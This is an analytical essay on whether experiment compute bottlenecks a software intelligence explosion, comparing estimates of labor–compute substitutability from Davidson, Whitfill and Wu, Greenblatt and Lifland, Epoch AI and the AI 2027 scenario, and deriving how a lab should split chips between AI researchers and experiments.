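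Without data on AI research, forecasters have borrowed estimates of σ from other industries. Epoch AI used Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of about 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing to argue that a lack of experiments would soon constrain a software intelligence explosion. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines this argument and calculates that such a value would limit AI software progress to about six times today's speed. Economists' estimates for other settings range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the limit anywhere between two and 100 times today's speed.

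Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research. In most economic data, the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion could change it by a factor of thousands. Estimates of σ over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies need time to reorganize around whichever input has become plentiful. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganize a lab in days or weeks.

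The factory data also don't show what happens when workers get smarter. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times.

Finally, he infers σ from the ceiling on how much additional researchers could speed up progress. He thinks it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed it up less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than 30-fold. They could rewrite every part of the software, design far better experiments and stop bad ones early, whereas a washing machine factory has few comparable opportunities. A ceiling above about 30 implies that σ is at least 0.83, so he settles on a range from 0.83 to 1.

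This last step narrows the range the most, and it rests on a judgment about the question in dispute. Davidson accepts that a skeptic could believe the maximum speed is low. He also thinks values within his range give similar results until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. Under the formula, however, the results appear to diverge earlier, because a 1,000-fold increase in labor already gives a tenfold gain at one end of the range and a 32-fold gain at the other.

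### What five AI researchers expected

Forethought also interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024 for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The interviewers asked them to imagine that each employee at their company was replaced by 30 digital copies with the same skills, thinking 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times as much research labor. Compute for training and experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on separate, additional chips.

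The table gives the researchers' estimates. The last three columns show how much faster they thought the experimental parts of a project would go with each improvement.

| Researcher | Usual progress, and the time it would take | Overall speedup | No bugs | Better design | Smaller tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4–5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5–3 times | 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.05 times |
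| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 times | 1.5–2 times | Less than removing bugs | More than removing bugs |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 times | 2–5 times | 2–4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3–4 | 2.5–10 times | 2–5 times | 2–5 times | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1–2 | 3–10 times | 1.05 times | 1.1–1.15 times | 1.15–1.2 times |

Most of them said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. Another thought competent researchers already chose experiments about as well as the noise in the results allowed, while a third expected large gains from choosing better, because a few experiments produce most of the value.

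Much of the disagreement concerns small tests. Coding time usually limits how many of these a lab can run, so abundant labor would allow many more. Better debugging would help large runs less, since researchers already remove most bugs at smaller scales. One researcher doubted that small tests could replace large ones, because some techniques work only in large models. For example, training on human feedback improved GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might have done nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2.

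The answers allow a rough check on σ. With equal weights and fixed experiment compute, 900 times the labor gives a twofold gain if σ is 0.5 and a 20-fold gain if σ is about 0.93. Davidson's range of 0.83 to 1 would give a gain of 10 to 30 times. Only Researcher 3 consistently expected a gain that large, though Researchers 4 and 5 expected tenfold in their most optimistic answers.

The comparison is probably a little unfair to Davidson. The researchers were estimating overall progress, which comes partly from compute growth that extra labor wouldn't speed up. Their figures therefore imply a larger acceleration in software progress alone. On the other hand, Forethought found the five through its own contacts and thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fast progress. The five also spoke before AI agents could do much research, so none had seen how such agents use compute.

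### Two estimates from the same data

Another way to estimate σ is to look at how labs respond to prices. Suppose σ is 2 and a lab spends efficiently. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the lab will use about 2% more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu used this relationship in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to make the first estimate of σ for frontier AI labs. They studied DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024.

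Labs don't publish most of the figures, so Whitfill and Wu had to piece them together:

| Quantity | How they estimated it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Headcounts from PitchBook, a business database | Includes people who don't do research |
| Average pay | Accounts for DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); job postings, salary websites and news reports for the rest | Much guesswork outside the accounts |
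| Price of compute | Rental prices of the chips each lab was probably using | The mix of chips is uncertain |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates for each lab's notable models | Repeats the previous year's figure if a lab released no major model |
| Research compute | One-third of training compute | Comes from a single report about OpenAI in 2024 |

Where they lacked accounts, they took the salary of a mid-level research scientist and assumed it was 40% of total pay. The final dataset has 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, although the years they list add up to only 25.

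Whitfill and Wu first compared research compute per employee with the price of compute relative to pay. This gave σ = 2.58, which would make labor and compute strong substitutes. They then replaced total research compute with the number of *near-frontier experiments* a lab could run, which is its research compute divided by the size of its largest training runs. This assumes that a lab building bigger models also needs bigger experiments. With this change, σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the margin of error easily includes 0, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

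A simplified example shows why the same behavior by a lab can give opposite answers. Suppose that pay stays constant, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and a lab responds by using 400 times as much research compute per employee. Suppose also that its largest training run grows 400-fold. If we count compute, a tenfold fall in price has led to a 400-fold rise in use, so σ is about 2.6. If we instead count tests run at a given fraction of the largest run's size, each test costs 40 times as much as before, because it needs 400 times the compute at a tenth of the price. The lab still runs just as many of these tests per employee, so σ is 0.

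Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods:

| Version | σ using total compute | σ using near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for other influences on pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

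They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case. But calculating the price of compute differently lowers the total-compute estimate to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, so even the evidence for substitution is less secure than the main estimate suggests.

A more basic problem with the near-frontier estimate is that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, because Whitfill and Wu set research compute at one-third of training compute for every lab in every year. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed a lot. The one-third ratio is also in doubt for 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite Josh You's estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went to experiments and other work outside its final training runs. An error in the ratio would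 cancel out if it were the same every year, but not if the true ratio rose or fell over the decade.

Whitfill and Wu offer one argument for the near-frontier version. If total compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change σ, but it changes σ completely. This argument is weaker than it looks because they calculated research compute from training compute. Once training compute is in the equation, the only part of compute per employee left to explain is the number of employees.

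### Why the threshold matters

Whitfill and Wu also worked out what σ would mean for a software intelligence explosion. In their model, better algorithms let a lab run more copies, while its research compute stays fixed. If β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, progress accelerates without limit under these conditions:

- **σ above 1:** λ must be greater than β.
- **σ equal to 1:** λ multiplied by the weight of labor must be greater than β.
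- **σ below 1:** β must be negative, meaning that progress would accelerate even with a constant human staff.

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, so in this model an explosion is plausible only if σ is at least 1.

Even σ = 1 may be too low for an explosion. Ho and Whitfill estimate that each year since late 2022, OpenAI's compute has grown about 3.7-fold, its staff 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of AI software about threefold. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, λ ÷ β is about 0.96. An explosion at σ = 1 requires a third of λ ÷ β to exceed 1, but it is only 0.32. Their other estimates of λ ÷ β, which measure research effort by counting published papers, are above 1 but also fall below it when divided by three.

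All these conditions assume that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run each AI researcher but not the compute needed for each experiment. If a software improvement halved both, the lab could run twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments. Research output would then double at any value of σ, and an explosion would again require only that λ be greater than β. Whether better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for each experiment could therefore matter more than the value of σ.

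### Do experiments get cheaper?

Better algorithms could let researchers run more experiments on the same hardware. If they let someone train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, as Eth and Davidson imagine, every researcher with a laptop can run GPT-3-sized experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest that by the time AI has automated AI research, training a model about as good as GPT-4 might take 100 H100s for a week.

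The objection is that labs want to improve their newest models, not older ones like GPT-3. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at the previous level of capability. But if it also uses the new algorithms to train a better model, it can run no more experiments near the new frontier than it could near the old one.

Davidson gives two replies to this objection in his Forethought essay. First, labs may not need near-frontier experiments, because they may be able to extrapolate from tests that use smaller and smaller fractions of their compute. Second, the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If these experiments were the real limit, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

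OpenAI's experience with GPT-4 gives some support to extrapolating from small experiments. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI accurately predicted some of the model's properties from runs with less than a thousandth of its training compute. But OpenAI was predicting how well a known method would work on a larger scale, and it is harder to tell from a small model whether a new method will work at all. For example, experiments on GPT-2 might have led researchers to abandon training on human feedback.

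The historical argument is good evidence against a strict limit, but the past decade may be a poor guide to a period with a fixed chip stock. Eth and Davidson point out that each increase in scale may have given researchers a new set of easy discoveries, such as algorithms that work only in models too large for anyone to have trained before. Without new chips, researchers could run out of these discoveries. Eth and Davidson first guessed that each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles the quality of AI software between one and four times. For this and related reasons, they lower that estimate to between 0.5 and two times when hardware is fixed, a range that includes both acceleration and slowdown.

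Labs could also change what they work on. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model for particular tasks, takes little compute, and one of Forethought's interviewees said that a shortage of talent limits it more than a shortage of chips. Improving prompts and the software around the model also requires few large experiments. Davidson argues that the bottleneck argument fails if even one such route works. A lab could also cut its biggest training run to a tenth of the size. It could then run ten times as many experiments near that scale, though it would lose some of the capability that a larger run would have provided.

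Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, software improvements alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year.

### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Greenblatt and Lifland use three imaginary companies to consider what would happen if a lab had less labor. Each company uses 10 million H100-years in total, so they differ only in their researchers and how long those researchers have to think.

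| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | Median at a frontier lab | Typical of a lab that has hired quickly | Among the world's best |
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| H100s per person | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

The thought experiment leaves out how hard it is to fit a year's experiments into a week, and the advantage of having time to run a single experiment for years. Greenblatt's guess that SlowCorp would be at least ten times slower than NormalCorp implies a large speedup for AutomatedCorp, unless today's labs are at a special point where having fewer researchers would slow progress a lot but having more would hardly speed it up.

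With σ = 1 in the formula, a hundredth of the labor makes research ten times slower, and 100 times the labor makes it ten times faster. With σ = 0.5, a hundredth of the labor makes research about 50 times slower, but 100 times the labor makes it only twice as fast. So someone can accept Greenblatt's guess about SlowCorp and still doubt his estimate of a 20-fold speedup for AutomatedCorp.

Greenblatt and Lifland illustrate this possibility with a wheat farm. The farm would produce far less with a hundredth of its usual water, but 100 times the usual water wouldn't help much. A lab that divides its budget well between staff and compute might be in a similar position, with neither input in great surplus. They doubt that this makes much difference, because AI research now uses more than 10 million times as much compute as it did in 2012, when the image-recognition model AlexNet started the deep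 learning boom. If labor and compute worked well together only within a narrow range of ratios, such a large change should have made one of them nearly worthless.

This reply works only if total compute is the right measure. The number of near-frontier experiments didn't grow 10-million-fold, because the largest training runs grew enormously too. If those experiments are what matter, the history since AlexNet would show that labs can make progress with a fairly steady number of large experiments and a growing staff, but not what happens when the staff suddenly grows much faster.

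Greenblatt and Lifland also ask us to imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones. The aliens could also argue that more labor wouldn't help, and they would be wrong, since faster and better researchers would give them labs like ours. This is a good reason not to assume that extra labor stops helping at exactly the human level. But the aliens would have more chips than they could think of uses for, whereas our labs already appear to be short of compute, since at least one of Forethought's interviewees described a queue of experiments waiting to run.

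SlowCorp would also be working with research methods that suit other companies. A lab that had always worked with 625,000 H100s per person would probably have automated much more of its testing and would need less human attention per run. Similarly, AutomatedCorp might at first waste most of its new labor, then develop methods that use less compute. Both cases fit Davidson's point that σ is higher when organizations have time to adapt.

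### The search for a better estimate

No later estimate has settled the question. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, described the 2025 results as inconclusive. That month, GovAI also reported that the limited data make a software-driven explosion look impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but that nobody knows whether they must.

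Cunningham and colleagues would like labs to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, then measure how much progress each team makes. Using AI researchers instead of people could reduce the cost. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey could in principle reveal σ. It is below 1 if the two separate gains multiply to less than the joint gain, and above 1 if they multiply to more. But the differences are small. With equal weights and no parallelization losses, doubling both inputs doubles output. Doubling only one multiplies output by 1.33 at σ = 0.5 and by 1.46 at σ = 2, so the separate gains multiply to 1.78 and 2.12 respectively. Managers would have to guess very precisely to tell these apart. A trial that gave some teams 100 times the labor would show a much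 clearer difference, because their output would rise about twofold at σ = 0.5 and 30-fold at σ = 2.

Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, which would directly address the near-frontier question. Few organizations have enough compute for the most informative version of this test, which would require a frontier-scale training run.

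In a recent benchmark, extra thinking replaced some experiment compute. *TasteVal* (2026) scores AI researchers by a *compute multiplier*, which is higher for those that get more out of their experiments. It tested Claude Opus 5.0 at low, medium and maximum reasoning effort, plus a version that had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The multiplier rose with the number of tokens across the four settings. However, the test made one researcher think for longer rather than adding more researchers, and four settings are too few to show where the gains would stop.

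## How should a lab split its chips between running researchers and running experiments?

When a lab has a fixed stock of chips, every chip that runs an AI researcher is unavailable for experiments. If the lab used almost all its chips for researchers, they couldn't test their ideas, and if it used almost all of them for experiments, it would have too few researchers to make use of that capacity.

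Suppose a lab has 100 chips for research, each chip can run one researcher, and output is √(E × N), the formula for σ = 1. With 10 chips on researchers and 90 on experiments, output is 30. An even split gives 50, and 90 chips on researchers gives 30 again. If better software then lets each chip run four researchers, all three outputs double, and the even split is still best. At other values of σ, better software changes the best split, and the direction of the change depends on whether σ is above or below 1.

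### Deriving the best split

Let x be the number of chips running researchers and y the number running experiments. The lab then has N = e × x and E = y. For simplicity, e starts at 1 and the two inputs have equal weight:

**R = [½ × y^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × (e × x)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))**

The lab should keep moving chips from one use to the other until one more chip would add the same output in either. An extra chip on experiments adds an amount proportional to y^(−1/σ). An extra chip on researchers adds e researchers, each worth an amount proportional to (e × x)^(−1/σ). At the best split, these are equal:

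**e × (e × x)^(−1/σ) = y^(−1/σ)**

Raising both sides to the power σ and rearranging gives

**x ÷ y = e^(σ−1)**

The table shows what a lab that starts with an even split should do when e rises 16-fold. The last three columns show values as multiples of the starting level.

| σ | Best ratio of researcher chips to experiment chips | Researchers' share of the chips | Number of researchers | Output with the new split | Output with the old split |
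|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1/16 | 6% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 20% | 6.4 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.83 | 0.62 | 38% | 12 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 16 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 16 | 94% | 30 | 8.5 | 6.3 |

When experiments are hard to replace (σ below 1), the best share of chips for running AI researchers falls as each researcher needs less compute. The lab still ends up with more researchers. At σ = 1, the best share stays the same. If each chip can run 16 times as many researchers, the lab has 16 times as many at work, so one more is worth a sixteenth as much relative to an experiment, which cancels the gain from running more per chip.

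Moving chips from researchers to experiments also raises the ceiling on output. At σ = 0.5, unlimited researchers could at most double output if the number of experiments stayed the same. If running those researchers also took so little compute that the lab could give nearly all its chips to experiments, output could quadruple.

Unequal weights change the best ratio but not the overall conclusion. If labor has weight w, the best ratio is (w ÷ (1 − w))^σ × e^(σ−1). At σ = 1, researchers should get a share w of the chips. That share would be a third if, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, compute makes up two-thirds of research spending.

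The result also assumes that only researchers come to need less compute. If better algorithms make experiments f times as efficient, the ratio becomes (e ÷ f)^(σ−1), so an improvement that halves the compute needed for both leaves the best split unchanged. An AI researcher with better taste mostly raises f, because the lab learns more from each experiment. So when σ is below 1, better taste is a reason to give researchers a larger share of the chips, while reducing the compute each copy needs is a reason to give them a smaller one.

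Real chips aren't interchangeable either. A lab with both new racks and old eight-chip servers should run its AI researchers on the racks, which have far more room for stored contexts, and use the servers for small training runs. Each AI researcher then displaces fewer experiments than a count of H100-equivalents implies.

### AI 2027's forecast of chip use

In the AI 2027 compute forecast, Dean sets out how a leading lab might divide its chips as it automates research:

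| Share of chips | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 27% | 22% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
| Customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
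| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| *Researchers as a share of researchers plus experiments* | *20%* | *38%* | *40%* | *30%* | *22%* | *18%* | *15%* |

During 2027, the share of chips running AI researchers stays at 6% while the share running experiments rises from 14% to 35%. Dean argues that running more researchers would leave the lab with plenty of labor but too little compute for experiments, which he expects to become an increasingly serious bottleneck. This reasoning corresponds to σ below 1. The chips for the extra experiments come from customers and training runs. In the formula, the best ratio doesn't depend on the size of the research budget, so gaining or losing such chips doesn't change it.

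In the forecast, the ratio of researcher chips to experiment chips falls from 6:14 to 6:35, or to 40% of its starting value. For the formula to justify this, e would have to rise at least 2.5-fold, even at σ near 0, where the ratio falls fastest. Dean's figures for copies and speed imply that each unit of compute generates only about 1.5 times as much text at the end of the year as at the start, so the rest would have to come from more useful work per token. That is easy to believe in this scenario, since the AI goes from a superhuman coder to a superintelligence within the year. If e rose 16-fold, the shift would fit a σ of about 0.67, and if it rose 1,000-fold, about 0.87.

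Before 2027 the split shifts in the opposite direction, with AI researchers' share of the chips used for researchers and experiments doubling from 20% to 40%. The formula applies to AI that can already do the whole job, so this rise doesn't contradict it. While AI is still learning to do research, each new task it masters gives the lab another reason to run more of it.

Dean labels this part of the forecast a best guess rather than an informed forecast. He didn't derive the split from a model, so none of this is evidence about σ.

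### The case for running none

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, written in early 2025, takes the concern about experiments to its conclusion. Its argument has three steps:

1. A shortage of compute for experiments limits AI labs, and a shortage of researchers doesn't.
2. Every AI researcher uses compute that could have run experiments.
3. If its ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers, the lab loses experiments and gains nothing it was short of, so it should run zero copies.

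The article also objects to the usual assumption that a lab would run millions of researchers on the cluster that trained them, because the lab would then have nowhere to train the next model. This is a fair criticism of headcounts based on the whole training cluster, but it is a reason to run fewer copies rather than none.

For the first step, the article quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who thought the program would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". This is good evidence that compute matters, but if compute were the only constraint and extra experiments were as useful as the first, ten times the compute should make research ten times faster. The shortfall could mean that researchers are also scarce, in which case a fivefold gain at σ = 1 implies a weight of about 0.7 for compute and 0.3 for labor. The shortfall could also mean that when labs run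 more experiments at once, each one adds less.

A hypothetical lab illustrates how much the conclusion depends on σ. Suppose the lab has 4,000 human researchers and 400,000 H100-equivalents for experiments, and labor has a third of the weight. Its AI researchers are exactly as good as its human ones, and each needs two H100-equivalents, enough for 80 million tokens per workday at the rate Epoch AI estimated for GPT-5.

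The first AI researcher increases the lab's labor by one part in 4,000 and reduces its experiments by one part in 200,000. Even after allowing for the greater weight on compute, the gain is 25 times the loss. As the lab adds more, each brings a smaller benefit, and the best number depends on σ:

| σ | Best share of research chips for AI researchers | AI researchers | Output relative to running none |
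|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.7% | 3,500 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 14,500 | 1.26 |
| 0.83 | 21% | 42,000 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 32% | 64,000 | 1.99 |

Running no copies is best only if σ is exactly zero, or if each copy needs at least 50 H100-equivalents instead of two. The article is closer to right about how little copies would help. At σ = 0.2, the lab would nearly double its research staff but increase output by only 8%.

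The argument also treats researchers mainly as a source of ideas. More ideas of the same quality are worth little if a lab already has a queue of promising experiments. But AI researchers can also catch bugs and stop failing runs early, which saves the compute the article argues for protecting.

Labs have not followed the advice. Anthropic and OpenAI both run many research agents. These agents don't have better ideas than the staff, and OpenAI's staff still choose its research directions.

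The agents probably take up very few of the labs' chips. Anthropic was running about 30,000 agents in August 2026. At the rates that Artificial Analysis's benchmark of coding agents found for the GB300 and the H200, they would need about 1,300 to 21,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.1% to 2% of the stock that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The true share could be higher if Claude needs much more compute than DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model in that benchmark, or lower because Anthropic has added many chips since. If the estimate is even roughly right, a lab can run many agents today and give up few experiments.

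### What labs actually spend

Epoch AI has broken down OpenAI's spending on cloud computing in 2024, when OpenAI rented essentially all its chips. News reports based on documents for investors put training at $3 billion and inference at $1.8 billion. They also listed $1 billion for research compute, but OpenAI had charged only part of the research bill to that year's accounts. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI was spreading the bill over two years, which makes the full research bill $2 billion and total compute spending $6.8 billion.

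On these figures, research compute was about 29% of the total, seven times the 4% that AI 2027 gives for experiments that year. If OpenAI charged the whole cost to a single year, the share would still be 17%.

The two categories may not match, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research. Epoch AI therefore combined them into $5 billion of R&D and separately estimated that the final runs that produced OpenAI's released models cost about a tenth of that total. The table compares this breakdown with AI 2027's figures for 2024 and with Inference Magazine's split, which the magazine calls an extremely rough guess.

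| | Customers | Training runs | Experiments and other R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference Magazine's guess | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| AI 2027, for 2024 | 33% | 40% | 25% |
| Epoch AI, for OpenAI in 2024 | 26% | 7% (final runs of released models only) | 66% |

AI 2027 roughly agrees with Epoch AI on how compute is split between customers and R&D, but not on how it is split within R&D. Some of the disagreement comes from definitions, since Epoch AI's 66% includes generating training data and training models that OpenAI never released. But even if OpenAI used a fifth of all its compute to generate data, as Dean assumes, 46% would be left. Experiments could be as low as 4% only if unreleased models took up nearly all of that, which seems unlikely.

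AI 2027's forecast therefore probably starts far too low. OpenAI may already have been spending almost as large a share on experiments in 2024 as AI 2027 predicts for the end of 2027. Such a lab has less room to relieve a shortage of experiments by moving chips from elsewhere, because it has already moved many.

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, divide their R&D compute spending much as OpenAI does. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the documents that both companies published when they went public. Final training runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI, whose R&D budget was more than 20 times as large as either of theirs.

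Denain and Wu caution that spending isn't the same as computation performed, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. Spending is still the better measure for deciding how to split a chip stock, since a chip waiting for an experiment to restart isn't available to run a researcher.

They also expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because these companies can learn from others what works. The evidence is weak, since Z.ai doesn't fit this prediction and MiniMax, which does, also has its share fall to about 12% when its video models are excluded.

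Instead of choosing between researchers and experiments, a lab can also rent more chips or use some that were serving customers. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao (2026), said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that the company uses the same chips to develop models, speed up its own work and serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

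If AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has a reason to expand this research budget. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's model, a version of the σ = 1 case in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles the work a lab's researchers can do and chip prices stay the same, the lab should also double its R&D compute.

This matters for measuring how much AI has helped. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) credited AI with 80% of the past year's acceleration in the company's research, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Tadepalli argues some of this credit belongs to the extra chips, and with his weights AI's share falls to 44%.

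His calculation relies on Anthropic's incentives rather than on a record of how it used its chips. It also assumes that extra chips cost no more than the first ones. If a lab had to turn away increasingly valuable customers to free up each additional chip, it would expand its experiments by less than its researchers' productivity rose, so AI would deserve more of the credit.

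## How do scenario forecasts give a leader and a follower different research speeds?

The best way to split chips between experiments and AI researchers doesn't depend on how many chips a lab has, so a lab with half its rival's chips would run half as many of each. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the fictional US company OpenBrain leads in AI, and the fictional Chinese project DeepCent follows with half as many chips. The scenario gives each a research speed, but the takeoff forecast behind it models only one developer.

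### What the progress multiplier measures

The scenario expresses research speed as a *progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster a developer's algorithms improve with AI help than they would with human researchers alone. If AI helps a lab make five weeks of normal progress in one week, its multiplier is 5.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, defines the multiplier by comparing two versions of the same project. The first uses the latest AI to speed up research. The second can use AI only in fixed roles, such as generating training data or being the subject of an experiment. Neither version can expand its computing power by more than about 1%.

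The multiplier includes the time researchers spend waiting for experiments, so making coding 100 times faster doesn't produce a multiplier of 100. It also leaves out progress that comes from using more chips. AI 2027 attributes about half of normal AI progress to better algorithms and half to more compute. In June 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10 while its compute grows at the usual rate, so total progress speeds up by

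**½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5 times,**

which the scenario gives as about five.

Progress at a high multiplier may not last long. Suppose human researchers would halve the cost of training a GPT-4-level model every year and reach hard limits after five to ten years. With a multiplier of 100, AI would halve the cost every 3.65 days but reach the same limits in 18 to 37 days.

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure every company's AI against the same baseline, which is the staff and chips OpenBrain would have had if earlier trends had continued. Otherwise a company could raise its multiplier by firing researchers it no longer needed, since it would then be slower without AI. A difference between two companies' multipliers should therefore reflect only how good their AI is, not how many chips they have.

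### From 5 to 2,000

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the multiplier at four milestones. They also estimate how long people alone would take to get from each milestone to the next, then simulate how long each step would take with AI help. Training compute stays fixed throughout.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Time to next milestone, people only | Time to next milestone, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all | 4 months |
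| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 2 months |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

A company has a superhuman coder when 5% of its compute can run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all research work.

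**The coder's 5** comes from a list of ways to get more out of experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding would become about 100 times faster, but people would still choose the experiments, and each experiment would take as long to run. They then guess how much each effect would speed up research:

- Moving chips to the most urgent project: 1.5 to 3 times
- Running smaller experiments: 1.2 to 2 times
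- Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs: 1.2 to 2 times
- Designing more informative experiments: 1.1 to 1.5 times
- Having coders that are all copies and share blind spots: 0.8 to 1 times

The first effect depends on fast coding. Today, giving one team all the chips instead of a fifth of them might make it only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. If writing the code took almost no time, the team could go about five times as fast. Multiplying the five effects gives 5.8, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5. The scenario uses 4 when OpenBrain reaches this milestone.

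**The researcher's 25** comes from three methods. A longer list of effects like the one above gave 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected as too high. The second method starts with today's staff and changes one thing at a time:

| Change | Effect on speed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 times | A poll, adjusted by judgment |
| There are 30 times as many researchers | 3 times | Judgment |
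| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 times | A survey of eight researchers, adjusted by judgment |
| The researchers are copies and less diverse | About 0.5 times | Judgment |
| Total | 26 times (90% interval 8 to 139) | |

The first row contains the main assumption about experiments. If everyone works 30 times as fast with the same chips, they have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60% of their current speed. Since frontier research uses more compute, they lowered this to 40%. Extending it to a thirtieth gives 26%, and 30 × 0.26 is nearly 8. (They calculate 22% and get 7, which appears to be an arithmetic slip, but a small one compared with the uncertainty in the total.)

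The third method uses the five Forethought interviews about having 30 copies of every employee working 30 times as fast. The average answer was about a fivefold speedup in total progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this because algorithms account for only half of progress, then multiply by 2.5 to make every copy as good as the best researcher, which gives 24. The close agreement between the second and third methods surprised them, but both methods include the same factor of 2.5, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

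The last two multipliers extend the survey results beyond human ability. The eight researchers thought that raising skill at choosing experiments from the level of the company's median researcher to that of its best would make progress 3.25 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superintelligent AI researcher as two such steps above the best human. Since 3.25² is about 10, they multiply 25 by 10 to get 250. They then multiply by a rough factor of 8 to get 2,000.

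All four numbers come from arithmetic on guesses and small surveys. Kokotajlo and Lifland say their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

### Half the chips and half the pace

In August 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute and DeepCent has 10%. DeepCent progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit". It is two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 compared with OpenBrain's 25.

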